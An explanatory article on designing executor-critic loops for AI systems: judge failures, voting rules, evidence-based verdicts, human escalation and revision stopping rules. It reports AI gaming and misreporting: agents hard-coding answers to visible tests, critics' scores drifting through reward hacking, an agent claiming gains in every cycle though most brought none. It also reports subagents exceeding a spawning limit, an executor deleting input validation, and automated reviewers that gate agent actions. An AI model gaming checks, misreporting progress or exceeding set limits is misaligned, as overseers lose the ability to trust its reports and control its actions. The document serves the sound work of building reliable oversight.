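One retry is usually enough for random failures. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026) collected 6,204 responses from model judges. Eleven were truncated or empty at first, but a second request produced a valid response in every case. Frequent failures need a different remedy, such as software that forces the judge's output into a fixed structure. One judge in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) gave an unreadable verdict about 24% of the time in free text, but almost never with a fixed structure, which still let it write its explanation before its verdict.

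*Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) found that judges sometimes returned correctly formatted but empty answers, which are harder to notice than formatting errors. The controller should therefore check that the verdict and its evidence are present. It should also never guess what an unclear answer meant, since a program that searches for the word "accept" will find it in "I cannot accept this". *JudgeSense* (2026) keeps verdicts, refusals and malformed answers as separate outcomes and never converts a malformed answer to the nearest verdict.

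Mixing up errors and rejections also corrupts the records developers use to measure the system. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a network outage that a testing system recorded as 109 failures of the model's work. The system now records such cases as "inconclusive". *When Guardian Approval Goes Wrong* (2026) reports that Codex users could not tell a reviewer's timeout from a denial on screen until a fix in April 2026.

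An accept verdict can also be faulty. In *OmniStepBench* (2026), fixed rules flagged suspicious positive scores, and a second model reviewed them using the run records. The second model found 143 scores that the evidence did not support, including credit for runs that had timed out. A controller can catch the timeout cases without a second model by refusing any accept verdict for a run that did not finish.

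### How Viva La Vida made acceptance impossible

*VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes a system that looked for a proof of an open problem about error-correcting codes. No program could check the proofs, so GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro acted as critics. The controller accepted a proof only if all three approved, and it recorded any error or unreadable answer as a failure to approve.

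Each rule is cautious on its own, but together they let one broken critic block every proof. Of the twelve proofs that reached the critics, ten got no verdict from the Claude critic. Eight times it returned nothing the program could read, and twice the service reported an error. Those ten proofs could not be accepted, whatever they contained. The runs finished normally, the records looked like unanimous rejections, and the system alerted nobody. The three runs took 186 hours and cost $5,694.

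The fault did not change any of these twelve results, because the GPT critic gave a real rejection every time. But in ten of the twelve cases, the system would have rejected even a correct proof. Recording "no verdict" separately would have exposed the problem at the first failure. The developers would also have found it before the run if they had sent a known correct proof of something else through the whole process, because the controller could not have accepted the proof.

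A limit elsewhere in the system also failed silently. The executor could create helper agents, which could create their own helpers, but this was supposed to stop at a depth of five. GPT stayed within the limit, while Claude reached a depth of eight and Gemini reached 108. Rules in code need testing with every model they will apply to.

Gemini approved three attempts that GPT rejected, and called one "mathematically rigorous, complete". With Gemini as its only critic, the system would have announced a solution to the open problem three times. No expert has checked those three proofs, and Xu and colleagues did not test whether a second Gemini review would have caught the faults GPT reported.

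### What voting does to the error rates

Suppose two critics make independent errors at the rates of the running example, each accepting 20% of wrong patches and rejecting 10% of right ones. If either critic can veto a patch, a wrong patch gets through only when both accept it, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. A right patch must also be accepted by both, so its chance of rejection rises to 1 − 0.9² = 19%. A rule that rejects a patch only when both critics reject it lets through more wrong patches than a single critic would, but rejects fewer right ones.

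Critics often share errors, so the table includes cases where the second critic copies the first one's verdict half the time and cases where it always does.

| Rule | Second critic | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One critic only | – | 20% | 10% |
| Either can veto | Independent | 4% | 19% |
| Either can veto | Copies half the time | 12% | 14.5% |
| Either can veto | Always copies | 20% | 10% |
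| Both must reject | Independent | 36% | 1% |
| Both must reject | Copies half the time | 28% | 5.5% |
| Both must reject | Always copies | 20% | 10% |

The better rule depends on how often the executor is wrong. If 300 of its 1,000 patches are wrong, adding an independent critic with a veto blocks 48 more wrong patches and 63 more right ones. This is worthwhile if a wrong patch does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a right one does good. If only 50 are wrong, the same critic blocks eight more wrong patches and about 86 more right ones, so a wrong patch would have to do almost 11 times as much harm as a right one does good for the veto to be worthwhile.

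Larger panels run into the same problem with shared errors. Kohli's estimate that nine judges are worth about two comes from a formula. If $k$ judges make errors with an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the equivalent number of independent votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

The nine judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between judges was 0.391, and no number of judges with that correlation could provide more than the equivalent of 2.6 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all have agreed on a wrong answer. The best single judge scored 71.8% on this test, against 72.0% for the panel. On a similar test, it beat the panel by 6.5 points. A developer should therefore compare any panel with its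 best member before paying for the others.

Adding critics also raises the chance that at least one fails to answer. If each of three critics independently fails to answer 10% of the time, at least one verdict is missing in 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% of cases, making unanimous approval impossible. One retry reduces this to 3.0% if the failures are random. Even without retries, a rule that requires two approvals out of three is impossible to satisfy in only 2.8% of cases. Neither measure helps when one critic fails persistently, as Claude did in Viva La Vida, so the controller should count each critic's missing verdicts and alert someone when they become unusually common.

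Ignoring a missing vote and deciding on the rest can let through more bad outputs without any sign of this in the result. With two independent critics, either of which can veto an output, it would raise the false acceptance rate from 4% to 20% for outputs missing one vote.

### Computing the verdict from evidence

A controller can go further and compute the verdict itself, leaving the models to gather the evidence. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, built a system with six model roles, none of which can award a pass. It judges a finished piece of work as follows:

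1. A model turns the task into a list of required checks. It sees the task and basic information about the files as they were before the work began, but not the executor's answer, log or finished files. The executor therefore cannot narrow the goal to something like "the provided tests pass".
2. Another model attacks the list from both sides. It looks for a wrong output that would pass every check and a right output that would fail one. If it finds either, the list goes back for repair.
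3. For each check, one model proposes a procedure, another carries it out, and a third audits whether the result settles the question.
4. The controller combines the results by fixed rules.

| Verdict, from best to worst | Condition |
|---|---|
| Verified | Every check passed on conclusive evidence |
| Supported | Every check passed, but some of the evidence is limited |
| Partial | Every check that could run passed, but at least one could not run |
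| Unverified | A check failed to complete, or all the evidence comes from the executor's log |
| Refuted | Conclusive evidence shows that the output breaks an essential requirement |

Under these rules, uncertainty never counts as a pass. A crash, a timeout or a malformed answer is not evidence in the output's favour. If a requirement concerns the finished files, a role other than the executor must inspect them directly, and a log entry recording that the executor saw its tests pass is not enough. A refutation also needs conclusive evidence, so a doubtful objection is not enough to reject the work.

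Agent-as-a-Verifier ranked five recorded runs for each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks for agents. Of the 36 tasks with both passing and failing runs, it ranked a passing run first on 30. LLM-as-a-Verifier, which used the same model to score runs from their logs, did so on 24, and its strongest published version, which used a different model, did so on about 28. If several runs tied for first, Agent-as-a-Verifier got credit when any of them passed, which may favour a method with few verdict levels.

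The six misses show where computed verdicts still depend on the models. For two tasks, the system verified a failing run because it used the executor's results as the standard. In a database recovery task, for example, it compared the contents with the database the executor had repaired. For two others, it refuted the only passing run because it read the task too literally. One of these runs had imported a standard Python module that was not among the libraries named in the task. For the last two, the decisive checks could not run. A stronger model corrected some of the system's other mistakes but repeated the circular check and the literal reading.

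The evidence behind a verdict is useful even when the verdict contradicts the official tests. One program, written to find a matrix's dominant eigenvalue and a matching eigenvector, passed the benchmark's tests. Agent-as-a-Verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found a two-by-two matrix on which rounding errors made the eigenvector wrong. A developer can settle the disagreement by running the program on that matrix, which a score of 0.48 would not allow.

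Judging one run this way took tens of minutes, while producing the run took about three minutes and cost two cents. When an agent used the system during its work, it solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks instead of 63, but took about ten times as long. The study did not test how well the agent would have done with the extra time but no critic.

*FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to financial answers. Its controller accepts an answer only if every applicable check passes, and rejects it only if a deterministic check establishes a violation. Otherwise it abstains, even when a less reliable test, such as a trained text classifier, reports a problem.

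FinVerify checked 357 answers from financial agents, 190 of which were wrong. It accepted 69 right answers and 21 wrong ones, while a model judge accepted 155 right and 120 wrong from the same answers. FinVerify let far fewer errors through, but it also withheld more than half of the right answers, rejecting 65 and abstaining on 33. The comparison also reflects FinVerify's better evidence, because it had access to company filings that the judge did not.

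Those 65 false rejections came from a system that rejects an answer only when it can prove the answer wrong. A language model extracts the figures, dates and units before the deterministic checks run, and if it extracts the wrong figure, the checks can reject a right answer. Extraction errors are therefore a likely cause, but Guan and colleagues did not trace the individual errors. Where companies had filed the relevant data in a standard machine-readable format, the same design did much better, accepting one wrong answer out of 96 and rejecting 17 right ones. The judge rejected 247 right ones.

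### Thresholds on scores

Many critics return a score, and the controller accepts anything above a threshold. This works badly if the scores are close together. LLM-as-a-Verifier gave 139 of 180 runs a score between 0.45 and 0.55. For 14 of the 36 tasks, the top two runs' scores differed by less than 0.02. The scores are meant for ranking runs of the same task, but a developer who used 0.5 as a pass mark would accept or reject work based on differences of a few hundredths.

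Using two thresholds, with abstention between them, avoids forcing a verdict on doubtful cases, but it can leave many cases for people to review. An abstention band from 0.45 to 0.55 would have sent 77% of those runs to a person. The developer should therefore check the spread of scores on labelled outputs before choosing any threshold, and again after changing the critic, since a new model's scores may be spread differently.

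*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) analyses controllers that adjust their own thresholds as results come in. If such a controller never checks the cases on which it abstained, its threshold stays where it is, even if it is too strict, because there is no evidence for loosening it. Checking a random sample of those cases allows the threshold to loosen, though more slowly than checking all of them. A team can apply the same idea by having people label some of the outputs that the controller withheld.

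### When to call a person

Repeated rejections suggest that the two models cannot resolve a problem by themselves. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a critic reviews the agent's actions before they run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that if the agent cannot make progress after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user for approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes a similar rule for Codex, which stops after three consecutive denials or ten in the last 50 reviews. Codex reports timeouts separately and tells the agent that a timeout is not proof of danger.

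The limit on consecutive rejections catches an agent stuck on one obstacle, and the wider limit catches one that keeps running into different ones. Both limits should reflect how often the critic is wrong. If a critic wrongly rejects 10% of correct actions at random, about 4% of sessions with 50 correct actions will contain three rejections in a row, and about 2.5% will contain at least ten rejections. The critics in these products reject a much smaller share of actions. In a snapshot of OpenAI's own use, 720 of 10,000 actions needed review, and the critic denied seven. The agent found a safer alternative in four of those cases and asked the user in the other three, so people made three decisions instead of 720.

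People make poor reviewers when requests are frequent and routine. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code in a test environment and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode's critic blocked 89%. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. People caught six of the 116 commands that the critic missed, so having them also review everything it approved would have added little. Anthropic sells this product, and people may take more care with their own projects.

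Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of its permission requests. Most of the requests are probably safe, which would explain some of the gap, but people may also think harder about a plan than about a single command. An escalation should therefore give the person a decision they can make and the evidence they need to make it. When VReAct abstains, it reports the level that failed and the evidence the check examined. To judge a patch, the person would also need the original request, the exact version of the code and the failing test.

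When a person overrules the critic, the controller should log the verdict, the evidence, the person's decision and the reason. Trębacz and colleagues track overrides in Codex, along with rejection rates and the commands the critic flags most often. If people overturn most rejections of one type, the developer can change the rule for that type. The log covers only outputs that reached a person, so the team also needs to review a sample of accepted work to find false acceptances.

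### When a verdict should only advise

A weak critic can still be useful if its verdict has no power to block. In an earlier account of OpenAI's code reviewer, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, argue that developers bypass a check that is slow or noisy, so a reviewer should accept missing some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. It should report a finding only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost. If $q$ is the chance that the finding is correct, the value of reporting it is

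$$qS-V-(1-q)F$$

Here $S$ is what a correct finding saves, $V$ is the effort of checking the finding, and $F$ is the further damage from a false alarm, such as lost trust. Suppose a correct finding saves an hour, checking it takes ten minutes, and a false alarm does further damage equivalent to five lost minutes. Reporting is then worthwhile when $q$ is above 23%. With the better executor in the running example, 29.6% of the critic's rejections are justified, so they are only just worth showing to a developer. If the controller blocked every patch the critic rejected, more than two thirds of the blocked patches would be correct.

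OpenAI's reviewer was much more accurate than that, but authors changed their code after only 52.7% of its comments. This is a rough measure of accuracy, because authors can ignore a correct comment or follow a wrong one. Still, if every comment had blocked the change, nearly half of the blocks would have stopped code that its author chose not to change. Making comments advisory is also risky, because a team may start to treat a review with no comments as proof that the code is safe.

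GitHub lets a team start with an advisory AI reviewer and give it authority later. By default, Copilot leaves a review comment that, according to GitHub, does not count towards the approvals a change needs. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes an option that lets administrators make Copilot's approvals count for chosen repositories and file paths. Any new commit cancels the approval, so it never carries over to code that Copilot has not reviewed. A team could log the advisory verdicts for a few weeks, compare them with human reviewers' findings and later bug reports, and then count Copilot's approvals only for the parts of the code where its error rates are low enough.

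## Running the revision loop and stopping it

When the controller sends a rejected output back, the executor may fix the fault, but it may also break something that worked. Each round also adds another chance that the critic will accept a wrong output. The developer therefore has to decide what happens in each round, which version to keep and when to stop.

### One round, step by step

1. The controller saves the rejected version with the critic's objections and the test results, and drops any objection that a test has disproved.
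2. The executor receives the original request, the version to revise and the remaining objections with their evidence, such as a failing input.
3. The executor revises the work. It cannot edit the tests, the rubric or the request.
4. The controller reruns every deterministic check, including those that the previous version passed.
5. The critic judges the new version against the same rubric, in a fresh session.
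6. The controller compares the new version with the best earlier one and starts the next round from the better of the two.

Mistaken objections can mislead the executor. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, describe a system for olympiad mathematics with an optional step that reviews the critic's objections and deletes mistaken ones before the executor sees them. If the executor still disagrees with an objection, its instructions encourage it to reword the proof to avoid the same misunderstanding.

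The controller reruns every check because a revision can fix one thing and break another. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop for revising security-sensitive code that accepts a revision only if all tests pass, a scanner finds no new vulnerabilities, the change stays within a size limit and all listed protective functions are still intact. If a revision fails, the executor tries again, and when it runs out of retries the controller restores the previous version. With these checks, the system completed 77% of the requested changes, compared with 100% when nothing could block a revision.

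### Why to keep the best version and not the last

Repeated revision can make good work worse. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, had GPT-4o revise ten secure pieces of code ten times under each of four instructions. The average number of vulnerabilities per piece was 2.1 in the first iterations and 6.2 in the last three. Critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after five iterations. In one series of requests for efficiency, GPT-4o began by removing a bounds check to save time. Even requests to improve security introduced some vulnerabilities, though far fewer than requests for new features (38 compared with 158).

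Chen and colleagues found that 43.7% of GPT-4o's revision chains had more vulnerabilities after ten rounds than at the start. No critic checked the code between revisions, and GPT-4o is an old model. When they counted only serious vulnerabilities, the share was between 4.2% and 10.5% for three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Storing every version lets the controller return to an earlier one. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) compared stopping rules on the same set of drafts, which a small model produced by writing and revising answers to 60 questions over six rounds. Choosing the highest-scoring draft for each question beat always using the sixth draft by 0.115 on a quality scale from 0 to 1. No practical stopping rule gained nearly as much. But the same noisy scores were used to choose the best draft and to measure the gain, so part of the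 0.115 is luck. The scoring model also saw the correct answers, which a deployed controller would not have.

Keeping the highest-scoring version works only as well as the score measures quality. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that wrote a genuine C compiler, which passed 53% of the tests the agent could see and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version contained stored answers to the visible tests. It passed 97% of those and none of the hidden ones, and the search kept it because it scored higher on the visible tests.

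*Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cautious rule for when the critic's error rates are uncertain. The system keeps the saved version unless the new one beats it by a set margin in repeated verdicts. A developer can also prevent a new version from replacing one that passes more of the essential checks, and keep the older version in a tie.

### What repeated submission does to false acceptance

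Suppose the executor never fixes a wrong output and only changes its wording between rounds. If the critic has a fresh 20% chance of accepting it each time, the chance that it passes within $N$ rounds is

$$1-0.8^N$$

If a critic catches four out of five wrong outputs and every revision is still wrong, the chance that it lets at least one through is 20% in one round, 48.8% in three and 67.2% in five. These figures assume that the critic's errors are independent from round to round.

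If the critic always repeats its first verdict, the chance that a wrong output passes stays at 20% however many rounds there are. Most critics fall somewhere between always repeating their first verdict and judging afresh each round. If the critic repeats its first verdict half the time and otherwise judges afresh, a wrong output passes within five rounds 47.5% of the time ($1-0.8\times0.9^4$). Running the critic several times on the same labelled outputs shows which case it is closer to.

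As with repeated fresh attempts, a patch accepted in a later round deserves less trust than one accepted early. The next table shows the share of newly accepted patches that are wrong in the running example, where 300 of 1,000 patches start out wrong and the critic makes fresh errors each round.

| Round of acceptance | Executor changes nothing of substance | Revision fixes half of wrong patches and breaks a fifth of right ones |
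|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 85.9% | 15.8% |

The limit on rounds should depend on how often revision fixes faults. An executor that usually fixes them can have several rounds, while one that mostly rewords its work should have one or two.

A final check by a fresh critic removes many of the errors that accumulate. If it accepts 20% of wrong outputs, independently of the first critic, the 67.2% falls to 13.4%. It removes fewer if it misses the same errors as the first critic, so it should use a different model or evidence that the loop did not use. It will also reject some correct outputs. The controller should run this check once and send a rejected output to a person or record an abstention. If a rejection started another round of revision, the loop could keep revising the output until it passed the final check too.

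### How work can satisfy the critic without improving

Wu and colleagues point out that the acceptance rate can rise while fewer outputs are right if revision changes the critic's error rates. A rising rate therefore doesn't by itself show that the loop works. In the running example, 70% of patches are right and the critic accepts 69% of all patches. If revision lowered the share of right patches to 60% but made the wrong ones more convincing, so that the critic accepted half of them, the acceptance rate would rise to 74%.

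In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) observed a critic's scores drifting away from quality. GPT-3.5 revised 23 college application essays for five rounds, using feedback and scores from a second instance of GPT-3.5. This critic gave the revised essays much higher scores than human raters using the same rubric, and the human scores fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation was the only category in which both the critic and the human raters kept seeing improvement. The human scores for depth, detail and style levelled off or dropped.

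The gap between the critic's scores and the human ones was largely due to the shared history. Another instance of the same critic, which saw each essay without the earlier exchange, gave scores close to the human ones. The gap also stopped being statistically significant when the executor and critic saw different numbers of earlier rounds. GPT-4 had a smaller gap, and its essays kept improving in the later rounds. These models are old, but scoring each version in a fresh session is an easy precaution.

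The same thing happens with tests. Zhao and colleagues gave agents, including some built on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2-Codex, 30 large programming tasks. The visible tests covered each feature separately, and the hidden tests combined features. In one database program, the commands for joining, grouping and filtering tables all passed their own tests, but the program passed only 35% of the hidden tests because the parts could not share information about columns. More rounds of search did not reliably close such gaps between visible and hidden test results. Zhao and colleagues call every gap reward hacking, but deliberate exploits were rare. Most of the failures they inspected came from an agent fixing one visible failure at a time without building a coherent design.

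Adding visible tests for combinations of features cut the gap between visible and hidden test scores from 35 to 9 percentage points on the database task, but widened it by 25 points on the C compiler task. This is another reason to keep some tests out of the revision loop.

A narrow check can also let other faults accumulate. Chen and colleagues compared loops that used different checks to block revisions, then had Claude Opus 4.5 look for weakened protections that the vulnerability scanner could not detect. It found more of these at the end than at the start in 12.5% of revision chains with no checks, 20.8% with the scanner alone and 2.1% with the full system. In one case, the executor responded to a request to simplify the code by deleting a function that validated user input. The scanner reported nothing because the remaining code matched no known vulnerability pattern.

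Chen and colleagues suggest that passing the scan encouraged the executor to make larger changes. Their figures don't support this, because the total amount of code changed was almost the same with and without the scanner. If each method ran 96 chains, the increase from 12.5% to 20.8% would be from 12 chains to 20, which could be chance. The result is better evidence that a scanner fails to prevent this kind of damage than that it causes more of it.

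### Loops that mistake stagnation for progress

An agent that works for weeks can keep making plausible changes that achieve nothing. Park and Choi (2026) tested this in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* with an agent that edited a website to increase signups. A program simulated the visitors and counted the signups, but the agent couldn't see the count. The agent proposed six changes per run, and each went live only if an evaluator accepted it. The table gives averages over three runs with each evaluator, starting from about 33 signups.

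| Basis for accepting a change | Changes with no gain accepted | Improvements accepted | Highest signups | Final signups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own claim | 100% | 100% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model that read the files and changes | 40% | 63% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The simulated signup count | 0% | 100% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of them brought none. In one run that relied on the agent's claims, signups rose from 33 to 104 in three cycles. The agent then added praise from other users, an email box and a testimonial, and signups fell to 91. In runs evaluated this way, the final version was on average 19% below the best one.

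The stronger model had access to the changes but not to how the simulated visitors would react. Park and Choi tested this explanation with a second task, judged by five written requirements that could be checked in the files. The same model accepted no useless changes on that task. A critic that reads the work is therefore enough when the work shows whether it succeeded, but checking a claim about signups requires the signup data.

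The evaluator that Park and Choi propose for real systems runs as a scheduled process outside the agent's session. It reads the operating database, version history, web analytics and logs that nobody can overwrite, and ignores the agent's conversation. If the outcomes have not changed and the agent has no valid evidence of work, such as a code commit or a live page, the evaluator writes a rejection file that the agent must read first in its next cycle.

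The idea came from a consumer web service where an agent had run for six weeks and 61 cycles. The loop checked only whether each cycle had produced new analysis, and all 57 evaluated cycles passed. Meanwhile, signups, payments and other outside measures were zero or flat. After the service moved to an outside evaluator, the agent switched from writing analysis to releasing changes. This was a single case with no comparison, and a commit shows only that the code changed.

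The laboratory test used only the simulated signup count, not that evaluator. The comparison favored the count because changes that lowered it were never accepted and because Park and Choi also used it to compare the results. With three runs each, the final figures are rough. In one case, using the count rewarded the agent for removing email verification, a change the model critic had rejected because it would inflate the number of unverified signups. A team that uses an outside measure to decide which changes to accept still needs checks for what that measure leaves out.

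In three more runs, the agent learned only whether each change had passed, not the signup figures. It reached 110 signups on average, about as many as when it saw the figures. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from refusing bad changes and restoring the last accepted version. But the executor can't work out what to fix from a signup total, so this result is not a reason to withhold a failing input from it.

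### What a second review adds

*More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026) tested a second round of review on the same 30 artifacts and 150 planted errors as the study of second models, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the reviewer. After the first review, a separate session answered the reviewer's questions, and a new reviewer then looked for further errors with the questions and answers in view. The number of planted errors found rose from 2.64 to 3.03 out of five per artifact, and false positives rose by 62%, from 5.2 to 8.5 per artifact. These results are somewhat better than Song's description of them in the study of second models, which says that the second round did not improve recall.

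The second round still added mostly false positives, about nine for each new planted error, and on half the artifacts it found no new planted errors. A fresh second review found slightly more errors but added even more false positives. Some of these false positives may have been real faults, because the scoring counted any fault that wasn't planted as false. Song's precision score also penalised duplicate findings, which a program could merge, but even without the duplicates, the share of correct findings fell from about 34% to 26%.

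Song's explanation is that a reviewer asked for new errors will invent some once it has found the obvious ones. The second-round instructions did ask for new errors, so a developer should tell the critic that an empty list is acceptable. Some reviewers also started criticising the answers instead of the artifact, which accounted for three of the four new findings in one pilot case. Telling the reviewer not to do this helped only a little, which is another reason to leave earlier exchanges out of the critic's prompt.

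These reviewers looked twice at unchanged work. Another review is more useful after a revision because the critic has something new to examine. The controller should first rerun the test for each earlier fault, so that the critic doesn't have to search for new objections to justify the review.

### When to stop

Stopping at the first pass takes little compute but exposes the system to the 67.2% problem. Huang and Yang accept a proof only if it passes the critic five times. If critical errors or major gaps keep appearing, they abandon the proof and start over. The next table shows the results of such rules, using the running example's error rates and at most five checks.

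| Passes required | Unfixed wrong output accepted, fresh errors | Right output accepted before any rejection, fresh errors | Wrong output accepted if the critic repeats its verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 67.2% | 90% | 20% |
| Two in a row | 13.5% | 81% | 20% |
| Five in a row | 0.03% | 59% | 20% |

Requiring the critic to pass an output more times works well against random errors, but it sends more correct outputs back for needless revision. It doesn't catch an error that the critic misses every time. Huang and Yang say running their critic a few more times would very likely catch a critical error it had missed, but they did not measure this.

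The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, whether it used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5. Choosing the best of 32 answers from the same models had earned 21% to 38% of the marks. This comparison doesn't show how much the five-pass rule contributed, because the system also revised its proofs and could run as many times as it needed. The rule suits olympiad proofs because accepting a flawed proof is a serious error and making another attempt is easy.

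A controller can also stop when the work no longer improves. Shrivastava's most efficient version of this rule stops after two revisions in a row that barely change the answer's meaning. It used 38% fewer tokens (the units in which providers measure text) than six fixed rounds, with no detectable loss of quality. Having a model score every draft to detect improvement used more than twice as many tokens as running all six rounds. Waiting for the critic's approval saved nothing, because every question ran to the sixth round. On this task, the first draft was on average at least as good as the sixth, so skipping the loop would have saved the most tokens without lowering average quality.

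When a draft stops changing, the work may be finished or the executor may be stuck. *AstroReview* (2025), which describes a system for reviewing and revising telescope proposals, reports that the executor sometimes made only superficial edits while the critic repeated the same comments. The system stops when two drafts are more than 90% similar and the score has changed by less than one point, or after three rounds. A controller that stops for lack of change should record the work as stalled rather than passed.

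A fixed budget of attempts guarantees that the loop ends. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, tested 18 models on short programming problems and found that most lost 60% to 80% of their debugging effectiveness within two or three attempts. The models solved the easy problems first, so the drop reflects harder remaining problems rather than a decline in skill. *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation* (2025) gives the same explanation for GPT-4, which gained almost nothing after its third attempt, while a smaller model kept gaining until its fifth. That paper's system allows five attempts, as ExecCritic does. Adnan and Kuhn suggest using some of the budget for a fresh start, in which the executor gets only the original task.

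These models are far behind current ones, so a developer should set the limit on rounds from the system's own records. The developer should measure the share of wrong outputs that each round corrects, as judged by people or hidden tests, and stop the loop when another round would cost more than those corrections are worth.

In every round, Wu and colleagues recheck the earlier condition for intervening. Their method uses the critic's verdicts to update the probability that the current version is wrong and allows another revision only if that probability is above $d/(r+d)$, where $r$ and $d$ are the recovery and disruption rates.

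In a stress test on GSM8K, the share of correct answers was 60.6 percentage points higher with this rule than with five fixed rounds of revision, and the rule used 0.72 rounds on average. Five fixed rounds are a weak baseline because they give the executor repeated chances to make correct answers wrong. The rule needs up to 300 labelled pairs of outputs from before and after revision, and it becomes unreliable when the critic performs close to chance.

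### Why objections should not become facts

An objection is a claim about one version of the work, and it may be wrong. In the running example, about 70% of the patches the critic rejects from the better executor are correct. If the system stored the critic's reasons for rejecting those correct patches as facts, later rounds would start with false information about the code.

Even a correct objection can mislead when taken out of context. Xu and colleagues found this in Viva La Vida, the proof-search system in which one broken critic could block every proof. The system extracted lemmas (smaller results that might help in a later proof) from attempted proofs and from the critics' reviews. Since the critics never jointly approved a proof, every review was a criticism of a rejected proof. Of the 93 lemmas added to the library, 24 came from those reviews.

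In one review, a critic pointed out that a proof's equation gave 4/9, not 5/8. The library stored this correction as a lemma without recording that it came from a refutation, so a later executor could mistake it for an established fact about the open problem. Other stored lemmas were true but useless, such as one stating that a number above 3/5 is greater than 3/5.

The extraction program kept only statements that the source made and proved. This worked on invented proofs, which yielded 0.25 lemmas each, compared with 3.82 for genuine attempts. It failed on reviews because a critic often assumes something false to show what follows from it, and the library kept the conclusion without the assumption.

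Executors saw 21 of the 24 lemmas taken from reviews, and 174 of the library's 1,469 answers cited at least one. All three runs shared the library, and most of those 174 answers went to the GPT run, whose own proofs had never reached the critics. Xu and colleagues did not test whether these lemmas did any harm. The 26% of lemmas that came from reviews is not an error rate, because the 69 lemmas from attempted proofs were also unverified.

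Xu and colleagues suggest four remedies: extract nothing from reviews, label each statement with the argument it was refuting, mark everything from a rejected proof as provisional, and filter out trivial results. For most revision loops, it is enough to keep a log that records each objection, the version it applies to, the evidence, and whether anyone has confirmed it. The executor then receives only the objections still open for the current version.

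Past failures can still help if the system stores them as advice. In the loop built by Chen and colleagues, one component turned repeated failures into short rules, such as not deleting functions with "validate" in their names. With these rules, 52.7% of retries after a rejection succeeded, compared with 23.2% without them. The rules came from specific failed checks, and every revision still had to pass those checks. A rule can become outdated, for example when a validation function becomes redundant, so the log should show which failure produced each rule, and a person should be able to remove it.
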